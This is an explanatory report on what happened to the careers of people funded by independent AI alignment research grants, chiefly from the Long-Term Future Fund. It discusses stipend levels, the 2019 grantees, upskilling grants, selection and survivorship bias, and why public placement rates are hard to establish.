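# What happens to people's careers after an independent alignment research grant

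## What an independent alignment grant is and what can follow it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of this work happens inside companies, nonprofits and universities, but since about 2019 philanthropic funders have also paid individuals to do it on their own. An independent alignment research grant pays a person directly, not through an employer, for a fixed period of research or study, often three to twelve months.

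Many of these grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of the LTFF's successor, reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Those figures include grants to organisations and for some projects unrelated to AI. The LTFF's managers are now closing it. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, but several funders now run high-volume programmes, some for career transitions. Grants of this kind will therefore continue after the LTFF closes, but how they affect recipients' careers is much less clear.

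### What a grantee gets and goes without

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes John Wentworth's experience as a grant-funded independent researcher. He quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later. To him, independence means self-employment, where researchers have to work out what to do, how to be useful and what to aim for, usually without an existing agenda to follow. When he wrote the guide, he expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and decisions came back in roughly a month. He was delighted with the arrangement, but he was writing for people who want to set their own direction and already have something like graduate-level technical training.

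According to Wentworth's summary, Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's fund managers, thought a successful applicant usually needed either an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding and strategy. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing.

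The Long-Term Future Fund provides no health insurance, office space or operations support, and its stipends often offer less financial security than a full-time job, according to an appendix to *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), which covers the sixteen months from January 2022. Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, wrote there that managers commonly offered about 70% of what they thought the grantee would earn in industry, especially to new and unproven people. In *April 2023*, the copy of the report on the fund's website, Habryka (with Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees because they pay for insurance, payroll taxes and administration themselves.

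For someone who could earn $100,000 in industry, the 70% rule alone gives a stipend of $70,000, which Habryka estimates is worth about as much as a salary of $50,000 to $58,000. If the manager also adds the self-employment premium, the stipend is between $84,000 and $98,000.

Self-employment can cause problems unrelated to the stipend. Adam Shimi, a French researcher who commented on Wentworth's guide, reported that self-employed people in France have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan. He ran his own grant through a nonprofit to get a proper contract. By contrast, BlueDot, a British organisation that trains people for AI safety work, states in the terms of its *Career Transition Grants* that the grant is not a salary and creates no employment, worker or contractor relationship.

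Independent grantees also have no boss. rmoehn, an independent alignment researcher, wrote a page called *Job description* to clarify his own duties. Under "Reports To" he put "nobody", though he added that funders, mentors and people who gave him feedback counted in a sense. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* reports that its author loved the freedom, but nobody told him what to work on or whether he had done enough for the day, and he could not know whether another grant would follow. Daniel Eth, who evaluated grants for the LTFF, warned in a passage that the EA Forum's *Independent research* entry reproduces that solitary researchers can drift away from the real concerns of a field and that they lack feedback on both their projects and their skills. Without a manager, a grantee also has, by default, nobody who can describe a year of their work to the next employer.

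Not every grantee works alone. The ARM Fund, which LTFF managers set up in late 2023, lists on its *Grants* page $52,000 for Arthur Conmy to spend six months working with Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. That grant is independent in the legal sense, but it comes with a mentor who can vouch for him. BlueDot asks its grantees for weekly progress updates and may introduce them to people in the field. Reports of how well "independent researchers" did afterwards therefore depend a good deal on how many of them had a mentor like Nanda.

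### Research, upskilling and transition

Independent alignment grants can pay for research, upskilling or a career transition. A research grant pays for results. In October 2022, the LTFF gave Garrett Baker $96,000 for twelve months of alignment research. An upskilling grant pays for learning. In March 2023, Rusheb Shah received $50,000 to spend six months improving his technical AI safety skills through self-study and collaboration with researchers. A career transition grant, usually a one-off, helps a person move from one line of work or study into another. In November 2022, Simon Möller received $65,000 to spend six months moving into technical AI safety by working through a published curriculum and completing a project.

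All three examples come from *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, and they show that the labels overlap. Möller's grant was largely for study, so it could also count as upskilling. In its note on upskilling grants, the fund says they are meant to make people more knowledgeable, get them to change career, or both.

The distinction between research and upskilling grants still matters for judging outcomes. If Baker had produced an important result and then left the field, the grant might have been worth the money. Almost all the value of an upskilling grant lies in what the person does later, so a low placement figure counts more heavily against a programme of upskilling grants than against one of research grants.

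### Where people can go next

*There should be more AI safety orgs* calls independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. If that is right, most grantees will have to move on to something else, and the possibilities are these:

- A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A post on a safety team and a post making models more capable are very different outcomes, though a count of people who "joined a lab" merges them.
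- A nonprofit or a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute.
- A PhD, which for some grantees was the plan from the start.
- A new organisation. The LTFF gave Jessica Rumbelow $195,000 in March 2023 as seed money for one that would study interpretability.
- Another grant.
- An ordinary industry job, often the kind the person had before.
- No paid work, which an employer may later read as a gap in the CV.

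A record of what a grantee did next means little without a date. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology startup, received three to six months of support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, he planned to work through introductory alignment projects, but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship. The internship led to a full-time job. A survey could have recorded him as a grantee, an intern or an employee, depending on the month.

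Another grant is the hardest outcome to interpret. In Alexander Turner's case, repeated funding looks like success, as it would for a professor. He received $30,000 from the LTFF in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved a further $220,000 for a year of his own research. Habryka, who evaluated the $220,000 grant, disagreed quite strongly with Turner's research direction, but wrote with Bergal and colleagues that he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years.

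Shimi's case is different. He had finished a PhD in distributed computing in 2020, and the LTFF gave him $60,000 for a year of alignment research. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the decision in the LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) report, said he applies a fairly high bar to long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He was reassured partly by Shimi's research experience and about an hour a week of informal mentoring. Shimi also wanted to work at an organisation in the long run but had struggled to find a position during the pandemic, so Gleave thought it reasonable to support him while he searched. If the fund had renewed the grant because the search failed, the renewal would have looked the same as one of Turner's in a public database. Grant databases don't record which jobs each person applied for or which offers he turned down, and one would need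 to know both to tell the two cases apart.

The lack of another grant is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect the funder's budget at the time rather than the researcher's work. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because it had less money, and its managers estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 they had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar.

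### Why a placement rate can mislead

The placement rate, the share of former grantees who work in the field at a stated date, is a natural summary of these outcomes. It is useful, but it does not measure what the grants achieved.

A person's career after a grant doesn't show what they would have done without it. One anonymous recipient in the LTFF's 2023 list received $12,000 for two months of living expenses while waiting to join a US think tank. Another received $14,488 to study AI safety before entering the Civil Service Fast Stream, a British government graduate scheme, that September. Both may well count as placements, but both people had their next post lined up before the money arrived. Without a grant, people would often have entered the same career later. Cai estimates that he would have reached AI safety several months later without his grant, and Gleave thought that the LTFF's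 PhD grants had mostly led people to start a PhD earlier than they otherwise would have.

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who enters a group rather than from what happens to them there. BlueDot looks for applicants who can show that they are already moving into the field, and such people would probably do better than average even without a grant. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Gleave was often reluctant to fund PhDs because strong candidates can usually find money elsewhere, and a disproportionate number of the LTFF's applicants were therefore people whom other funders had rejected.

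Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. A former grantee with a good job in alignment may be more likely to respond than one who has gone back to web development. Public grant records have a similar gap. In the sixteen months to April 2023, the LTFF paid 327 grants, and 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports on theirs. A commenter on the forum version of the report was especially sympathetic to such requests from people who were very early in their careers and unsure of their plans. If many of the 52 fit that description, outsiders will have the most trouble tracing the people who were most likely to leave alignment.

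Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members who remain visible because they succeeded. Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients of its career funding, all of whom went on to relevant work or study. There is no reason to doubt the profiles, but they don't show how many grantees stayed in the field, because the funder could have found four such people even if nearly all the others had left.

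### An invented example

How much a grant program adds to the field depends on how many recipients would have worked in it anyway. Suppose a funder gives 100 people $40,000 each, or $4 million in total. If 60 of them later work in the field, but 45 would have done so without the money, the grants have added 15 people at about $267,000 each. The placement rate would be 60%, and dividing the $4 million by all 60 people would give a cost of about $67,000 each.

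If each grant costs *c*, a share *p* of grantees end up in the field, and a share *q* would have been there without the grant, then each additional person costs *c* / (*p* − *q*), but outsiders can observe only *p*.

| Would have entered anyway (of 100) | Work in the field | Added by the grants | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 | about $133,000 |
| 45 | 60 | 15 | about $267,000 |
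| 55 | 60 | 5 | $800,000 |

The cost per added person halves if only 30 people would have entered anyway, and triples if 55 would have. The estimate becomes very sensitive to small errors in *q* as *q* approaches *p*, and the two may be quite close for a funder that is good at picking people already on their way into the field.

Non-response can distort *p* as well. If 50 of the 60 people in the field answer the funder's survey but only 10 of the other 40 do, the survey will show 83% in the field (50 of 60) instead of the true 60%.

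The calculation understates the grants' benefit in one respect, because it leaves out research done during the grant and any time saved in entering the field. If the 45 people who would have entered anyway each did so four months earlier, that would add 15 person-years of work. However, the increase of 15 people is a net figure. The grants might have drawn in 20 people while 5 others, who would otherwise have taken a job in the field, lost touch with it during a year of working alone.

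The obvious way to estimate the real value of *q* is to follow similar applicants who did not get the money. The people whose grants the LTFF put on hold in 2023 would make a useful but imperfect comparison group. The managers thought their projects worth funding and held back largely because they were short of money. However, these applicants ranked below those who were still getting grants, and some of them may have received the money later. No public study of grantees' careers seems to include any such comparison group.

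## The first Long-Term Future Fund grantees, 2018–2019

People who received LTFF grants in 2019 have had about seven years to find a job, finish a degree or leave the field. Their careers should therefore be more informative than those of recent grantees, but there is little evidence about what they did next.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report describes an initial, hurried round of $95,500 that supported two research organisations, a summer school, a forecasting project and an informal conference, but no individual's own study or research. The fund then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and its managers reopened applications for the next round. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150, and its *August 2019* (2019) report lists another 13 worth $415,697. Habryka (2019) gives a total of $466,000 for 15 grants in November 2019.

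Sixteen of these 49 grants paid individuals to study or research AI safety or AI strategy. They totalled about $433,000, a quarter of the money, and went to fifteen people, because Tegan McCaslin received two. This count excludes grants for policy research, such as Jess Whittlestone's $75,080. The other 33 grants went to organisations, events, software and work on other subjects.

### Fifteen people and their plans

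The grants were small, and half of the sixteen were for $30,000. Stag Lynn's $23,000 had to last a year, and the managers expected Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's $30,000 to support about a year and a half of research. By comparison, the fund gave Garrett Baker $96,000 for twelve months in 2022.

Habryka argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's April report that low pay in the field often left people with so little saved that, when a job didn't work out, they had to look for short-term income instead of building skills or trying out at several organisations. After McCaslin left the research group AI Impacts, he recommended her first grant, of $30,000, partly to give her time to find the right place.

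Four of the fifteen grantees were students or about to start a PhD. Alexander Turner was in the third year of a computer science PhD and wanted to replace his teaching income. Sören Mindermann was about to begin a PhD at Oxford and asked for enough to roughly double his stipend of £15,000 a year. Alexander Siegenfeld was a fifth-year physics student at MIT, and Joar Skalse was entering the last year of an undergraduate degree at Oxford. If they finished, all four would have a degree to show for the period, regardless of how the grant-funded work turned out.

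For others, the grant took the place of a job or a degree. Nikhil Kunapuli had left an AI hardware startup he had co-founded, and Anand Srinivasan had left a software company where he was CTO. Lynn's case is the clearest. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended his grant, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's August report that Lynn would do more to reduce existential risk by developing his abilities and embedding himself in the effective altruism community than by finishing his undergraduate degree or working full-time. Zhu may have been right, but most employers look for a degree and a job on a CV. Lynn also didn't specify a job or course of study to take up after the grant. He planned to work on programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, and perhaps to be an unpaid assistant to someone busy in the community.

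Kunapuli, Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 for what Zhu called deconfusion research, which tries to clarify basic concepts before anyone builds on them. Srinivasan wanted a framework for proving what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. Zhu wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, would assess all three men's work. A good assessment could help them get another grant or a job at MIRI, but employers elsewhere could read it only if MIRI made it public.

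The November grantees had better references. Habryka reports in his short write-up of that round, *Long-Term Future Fund*, that Vojtěch Kovařík had just finished an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher spoke well of him. He received $43,000 to spend a year visiting research organisations and moving into AI safety. John Wentworth and Daniel Demski, who received $30,000 each, had both attended MIRI's summer programmes and impressed researchers there. Joe Collman received $10,000 for a solo project with guidance from David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whom Habryka trusted.

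Personal acquaintance mattered too. Zhu had co-founded the software company with Srinivasan, had been friends with Siegenfeld since they were undergraduates, and was living with Lynn when the fund made the grant. The fund disclosed these ties. Such connections to people already in the field are a likely source of selection effects in studies of grantees' careers.

### Sempere's review of the early grants

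In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere rated 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in each round, suggested the project. Sempere left another five grants, worth $195,000, unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest.

He deliberately ran only a brief search for each grantee on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. He did not contact most of the grantees, but he did write to at least one, the organiser of a community centre in Moscow. At least two years had passed since the grants, so most projects had had time to produce something a search could find.

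| Sempere's rating | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If one counts only the 17 that he could judge, the share rises to 65%. The six others could move the true figure anywhere between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of them went well. (The review itself speaks of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which fits the share of the money better than the share of the grants.)

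Sempere rated grants rather than careers, so none of these figures is a placement rate. When readers asked what he had meant by "expected", he explained that he judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan changed. A grantee could still leave the field after a successful grant or get a good job there after an unsuccessful one.

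Sempere published two of his ratings in full, including one for Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Miles had also told the fund that he hoped the work would help him become a technical AI safety researcher. The rating doesn't cover whether he became one, which wasn't necessary because the fund was paying for videos.

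The review also covers few of the fifteen individuals. At most six of the 23 rated grants could have gone to them, because their other ten grants came later in 2019. In his replies to readers, he said that individuals pursuing research directions had mostly done visibly well. Those who hadn't done so seemed to him to have less well-defined plans, though he conceded that he might be calling a plan badly defined because it had failed. He counted only one upskilling grant in the two rounds.

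The six grants with very little information are perhaps the most useful part of the review for studying careers. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he found that a number of them had led to work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He had at first been inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. A grantee may therefore have done the work even if none of it can be found online, but an employer looking up an applicant may well do a similarly brief search and find nothing.

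These six grants averaged about $48,000, while no individual in the April round received more than $30,000 for AI safety study or research. At least some of the six, whose details are missing, must therefore have been larger grants of other kinds, so it isn't safe to assume that they all went to solitary researchers.

Sempere also noticed that grantees who already had experience in the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He suggested a model in which people work on something unpaid, show that they can do it, and get paid for it later. Turner fits this model well. Before he applied, he had publicly reviewed mathematics textbooks and proposed a way to measure an AI system's impact on its environment. If the pattern is real, part of research grantees' success comes from skills they had before the grant. We shouldn't expect the same success from upskilling grantees, who by design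 often have no track record yet.

A fuller version of the review discusses each grantee, and some of the fund's managers reported finding it at least somewhat useful. Sempere kept it private because he thought that public verdicts could hurt people who had taken a risky bet in good faith, and that some of his verdicts might be wrong. That seems reasonable, but it means outsiders can't match his ratings to the grantees' later careers.

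### What they did next

The table lists all fifteen people who received a 2019 grant to study or do research in AI safety or AI strategy, because leaving out those without a documented destination would introduce survivorship bias. "Not traced" means that no one looked into the person's later career for this report, so it is not evidence that the person failed or left the field.

| Grantee | 2019 grant | Stated plan | Documented destination | Date of evidence |
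|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Study AI safety and machine learning before a PhD | Runs AI safety events and a shared workspace in Montréal | May 2026 |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Alignment research towards his PhD thesis | More LTFF grants, including one for a year of his own research | 2023 |
| John Wentworth | $30,000 | Develop a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about | Independent research on grants | When he wrote his guide to independent research |
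| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000, then $40,000 | Research AI forecasting and strategy | The second of these grants | November 2019 |
| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | Spend a year building technical skills | Not traced | – |
| Daniel Demski | $30,000 | Finish a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory, then continue similar research | Not traced | – |
| Vojtěch Kovařík | $43,000 | Move from mathematics and game theory into AI safety | Not traced | – |
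| Joar Skalse | $10,000 | Learn machine learning, then do safety research after graduating | Not traced | – |
| Joe Collman | $10,000 | Study AI safety and explore debate between AI systems as a safety method | Not traced | – |
| Sören Mindermann | $36,982 | Supplement a PhD stipend | Not traced | – |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Research self-reference with tools from category theory | Not traced | – |
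| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Find better ways to describe complex systems at several scales | Not traced | – |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Study safe exploration and robustness through biology | Not traced | – |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Formalise what AI systems can represent | Not traced | – |
| David Girardo | $30,000 | Find the basic elements for representing layered abstractions | Not traced | – |

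All four people with a documented destination were still working on AI safety or AI strategy at the date given. This is weak evidence that grantees usually stay in the field. Turner and McCaslin are in the table's upper half because the same funder gave them new grants and published them, and Wentworth is there because he wrote about living on grants. Someone who took a job at a lab or went back to software would not appear in any of these records. The evidence on McCaslin also stops only eight months after her first grant.

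Her second grant is still informative because the fund had explained beforehand what a second grant would require. Habryka recommended her in April 2019 without having looked into her research in depth. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that if she applied again in six months for money to work alone, he would want to spend much more time on her output and on how she chose her questions. By November, he had received good testimonials from researchers he trusted and seen drafts of two projects, one of which compared evolution with the training of deep learning systems. The renewal therefore seems to reflect a judgement of her work, though neither write-up covers how her search for a position went.

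Lummis is the only one of the fifteen whose record reaches 2026. When he applied in 2019, he planned to read the standard textbooks, program well-known reinforcement learning methods from scratch, build a public index of AI safety papers and then start a PhD in machine learning. Habryka felt least confident about this grant of those he recommended in that round, but it was also the smallest in the round, so he was comfortable with fewer checks. He thought time to study could keep people on an academic path from going straight into work that makes AI more capable, and he hoped Lummis would help build an alignment community in Montréal.

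That second hope is close to what happened. In 2018 Lummis had already co-organised an AI safety "unconference", a meeting whose participants set the programme, alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference. A later funding request, Horizon Events' *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events* (2024), lists further unconferences in 2019 and 2022, an online one in 2024 with 400 registered participants, a seminar series, and a newsletter with more than 950 subscribers. In a comment on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for money, Lummis wrote that he had taken part in AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, in 2024 and would return in 2025 to lead a team. He had mentioned the camp as a possibility in his 2019 application.

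The work has continued since. On May 2, 2026, Lummis invited subscribers to that month's seminar on formal guarantees for advanced AI (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar May 2026*). The day before, his nonprofit had opened a workspace for eight to ten people. *Ω Labs is open in Montréal* (Orpheus, 2026) describes it as a place for researchers, engineers, organisers and students, funded by memberships and donations.

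He has thus stayed in the field for seven years, but it is much less clear whether he has earned a living from it. Horizon Events reported that he and his colleagues had funded most of the 2024 work themselves, with LTFF money for the online unconference and six months of seminars, and some small donations. For 2025, the request included a minimal option in which $3,000 from donors and Lummis's own money would cover a day and a half of his time each week. The nonprofit, whose legal name is HΩ, says in its review of 2025 that volunteers ran it throughout the year. It had secured money for the 2026 seminars but for none of its other projects, and it said further donations could make paid employment possible for its team. A survey of whether grantees work in AI safety would count Lummis as a success, even though he may well not have had a paid job in the field in 2025.

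Neither document says whether Lummis ever began the PhD. If he didn't, the grant would count as a failure in a strict comparison of plan and outcome, even though he went on to do something the fund had hoped for. It is also hard to credit the $10,000 with much of what followed. He was organising AI safety events before he received it, with a separate LTFF grant of about $4,500 for the 2018 unconference, and he might have continued without it. The months of study may have helped him choose speakers and topics, but neither the funding request nor the 2025 review mentions his studying.

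## Upskilling grants from the Long-Term Future Fund since 2021

In 2019, the LTFF made very few grants for study like the one Lummis received. They became much more common as the fund grew. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund's list of grants for January 2022 to April 2023 has 28 entries that include the word "upskilling" or a close variant, totalling about $797,000. Half were for $18,000 or less, and the largest was for $110,000. The true number is higher, because this count leaves out similar grants with other descriptions, such as Möller's, and any that the fund didn't list.

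### What the fund wanted from them

The LTFF's legal team asked for the two-sentence note on upskilling grants in the April 2023 report. The note covers only the two aims already mentioned, more knowledge and a change of career, and the grants' charitable purpose, which is to encourage qualified and thoughtful people to work on global catastrophic risks such as advanced AI.

By this definition, someone who studies alignment for six months and then returns to a software job has still achieved one of the grant's aims. The note sets no target for how many recipients should end up in the field, so there is no official standard for judging a placement rate.

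Parikh set out the eligibility criteria in a separate appendix. Applicants had to show that they had the skills for the work or study they planned, through experience, credentials or a particularly remarkable application. Those who wanted career support also had to show a strong interest in a priority area, such as AI risk. The intended applicants were people early in their careers, people considering a move to higher-impact work and people with several years of experience. When a reader objected that this seemed to exclude very senior people, someone from the fund replied that applicants with ten or more years of experience were welcome too. Parts of the appendix were apparently a compromise with Effective Ventures, the fund's legal sponsor.

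### From study to a job

Neither the note nor the appendix explains how a few months of study should lead to a job. The list of grants suggests a fairly simple route in which the recipient studies, completes a project that others can inspect, and uses it to apply for a job.

In March 2023, the fund gave an anonymous recipient $5,300 for three months of machine learning study. The recipient, who was moving into AI safety from PhD-level mathematics, planned to replicate an interpretability paper and eventually publish write-ups. Replication is a sensible choice for someone with no record in the field, because the original paper provides results to compare against and an employer can read the code.

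Amrita Nair received two grants. The first, in July 2022, was $1,000 for three months of study to find out whether technical AI safety was a good fit. The second, in February 2023, was $5,000 for three months of work on an experiment proposed by Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher. That work could produce something to show an employer. Jonathan Ng received $16,000 in August 2022 to study machine learning, write up what he learned, and visit Berkeley, where MATS, a mentored research fellowship in alignment, ran its programme. Such a visit could help him meet people who might later hire or recommend him.

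When making upskilling grants, the fund's managers cared less about whether the proposed research was promising. In their report on May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Some managers were sceptical of his research directions but didn't consider this critical, because the grant was for building skills and a career. They also thought that a master's degree would be less hard on a person than independent research, since universities offer more social support, and that the credential would help with a PhD or a policy job. Someone who studies alone has no such credential and has to rely on their project to persuade employers.

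Even a good project may not be enough to get a job at an AI safety organisation. In early 2023, Thomas Larsen, another fund manager, evaluated a $50,000 research grant for Joseph Bloom. He encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations too, because he thought people were generally more productive there than on their own, but he considered the jobs so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one. Bloom already had an interpretability result that Larsen liked, and a reference had placed him among the top three participants in a training programme. Someone finishing three months of self-study could hardly count on a job if Bloom was likely to be turned down.

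Another grant was the obvious fallback, but it became harder to get during 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund raised its bar several more times that year because it was short of money. The bar peaked around September and later returned to roughly its early 2023 level. One person who applied in late April wrote on the EA Forum that two emails over four months had gone unanswered, and someone from the fund apologised. A delay like that may force an applicant who is living on savings to give up on the grant before the fund decides.

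The fund also became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, on the grounds that other funders and employers had taken it up. This was probably good for the field, but anyone who had just spent a grant retraining in interpretability now depended more on those funders and employers.

### What the fund knew about its recipients

In the comments on the April 2023 report, a reader asked what fraction of upskilling recipients were doing impactful work in the relevant area several years later. Someone from the fund replied that it had nothing public, but that some internal "lightweight measures" suggested the grants were often pretty useful for speeding people up and for getting them into impactful work, whether or not in the area they had studied.

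The fund's representative added that the fund had little multi-year data because it had been making such grants for only one or two years, but that people often moved into impactful work quite soon afterwards. When a commenter pointed to Lummis's 2019 grant, the representative accepted the correction and said the fund had only recently begun making these grants in large numbers.

The staff knew many of these people and may well have been right. But "often" could mean 40% or 80%, and the staff didn't explain in their reply what the lightweight measures were. They also counted impactful work outside the recipient's area of study. That is fair for judging whether the money did some good, but a prospective grantee can't use it to estimate their chance of finding a job in alignment.

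The managers may also not have seen a representative group. In another forum discussion, one of them said they did not have time for proper follow-ups. For the time being, this manager expected to look closely at past grants when grantees reapplied, which many probably would. Grantees who have taken a job at a lab or gone back to web development have little reason to reapply, so a fund that relies on repeat applications will learn most about people who are still living on grants.

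The closest thing to a placement rate for this group is an EA Forum commenter's check of about 18 past recipients of early-career LTFF grants, which took no more than about 20 minutes. At least 14 (78%) were doing clearly relevant work in AI safety, effective altruism or reducing global catastrophic risks. The commenter couldn't quickly work out what the other four were doing.

This is mildly encouraging. It fits what the fund's staff said, and if the four missing people were also doing relevant work, the share would be 100%. The commenter didn't explain how they picked the 18, how long ago those people had received their grants or how many had paid jobs. Even if the 18 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 91%. The commenter didn't think the exercise should change other people's minds much. Someone else replied that LTFF grantees were already the most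 persistent and accomplished applicants, which would be another selection effect.

### The evaluations that the fund promised

In the same 2023 exchange, the fund's representative said that it was conducting retrospective evaluations, with a particular focus on upskilling grants. It was trying to work with outside groups to reduce personal and institutional bias, although these groups would probably still come from the effective altruism community. The representative expected the evaluations to come out eventually and hoped to share more concrete data within a few months. One reader said that they and other grantmakers would be extremely interested, because the success rate would affect how readily they recommended upskilling and independent research.

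The fund appears never to have published the data or the evaluations. Its next report, by Zhang and colleagues, discusses outcomes only for some of the grants it highlights, and gives no figure for what recipients of upskilling grants did next. Among the highlighted grants, only the write-up of Mukobi's records a new career step for a named recipient. Four of the six PhD programmes he applied to had accepted him. The announcement of the fund's closure in 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, does not summarise grantees' careers either. In it, the outgoing managers say the fund's track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the judgement was good without knowing what happened to the grantees.

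Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assessed the LTFF in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* concludes that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it assessed, including planning and correspondence, and its published findings on the LTFF cover the fund's grantmaking rather than its grantees' later careers. It asked the fund to record more and better reasoning for its grants. Such records would also help a study of careers, because it is hard to judge whether a grant worked without knowing what the fund expected of it.

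The LTFF is not unusual in this respect. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Where programmes discuss what their participants would have done otherwise, they rely on the participants' own answers. The audit estimates that total spending on such programmes is at least $70 million. Kairos, which works in this area, has just raised $50 million based on what it called a shallow retrospective of around 80 people. LTFF grantees had less structure around them than programme participants, so it is riskier to assume that they did equally well.

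The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may evaluate its grants better. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new team promises quarterly reports with some assessment of impact, starting before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* adds that the new fund has agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027. Neither document commits the fund to tracking careers. The team is also more interested in new organisations, because it thinks the field already has many ways to develop people, including upskilling grants. Individuals can still apply, but a study of the new fund's grantees might not tell us much about the people the LTFF paid to study.

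### Why outsiders can't do the count themselves

An outsider can't look up every recipient because the public list doesn't name them all. The 52 grantees who asked the fund not to report on their grants received $1.41 million, about 12% of the $12.16 million that the fund paid out in those sixteen months, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. Such requests were rare earlier, with only 2 of 34 grantees making them in the second half of 2021, according to *December 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues.

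Besides the 52 grants that the fund left out, the list for January 2022 to April 2023 has 69 entries under "Anonymous", worth about $2.1 million, which give the purpose and amount of a grant but not the recipient. Together, these make up about 120 of the 327 grants the fund paid, or more than a third. From May 2023 to March 2024, another 25 grantees, who received $790,251, asked for anonymity in the list, and 13, who received $529,819, asked that their grants not be reported publicly at all.

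Upskilling grants may be especially hard to trace. Ten of the 28 in the earlier list (36%) are anonymous, compared with about a quarter of the whole list. The difference could easily be chance, but that many anonymous grants would still make a placement rate very uncertain. The other 18 grants went to 17 named people, because Nair received two. Suppose a researcher found all 17 and 13 of them, or 76%, were working in the field. If the ten anonymous grants went to ten other people, the true share among all 27 could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. This range doesn't account for any upskilling grants among the 52 that the fund left out.

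Grantees' reasons for asking for privacy may be related to how their careers turned out. Someone from the fund wrote that almost all of its grantees were closely involved with the effective altruism community or related communities, and that most who asked for privacy didn't want this association to be widely known. Only a small minority asked because their work involved dangerous information. This strengthens the earlier worry that the people most likely to leave alignment are the hardest to trace, because someone who expects to apply for ordinary jobs has more reason to hide the association. But some anonymous recipients were heading for governments or think tanks, and may have wanted privacy because their careers were going well.

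Linchuan Zhang, the later report's main author, became slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants over the year it covers. He suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. He understood why individuals would do this but thought it left everyone else worse informed. Another fund manager disagreed.

The fund should be able to publish a placement rate and still protect grantees. It knows who the anonymous recipients are, and a total such as "19 of 28" would not identify any of them. The Transformative AI Fund plans to include private grants in its aggregate reports, which would solve much of this problem if those reports covered careers.

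### The argument for a higher bar

In a discussion on LessWrong, one user argued that grantmakers should give money much more freely to talented young safety researchers, who often can't yet prove their ability and would be far less productive in a large nonprofit. Another commenter, who had benefited a lot from early-career funding, felt bad about disagreeing but thought the bar should be higher.

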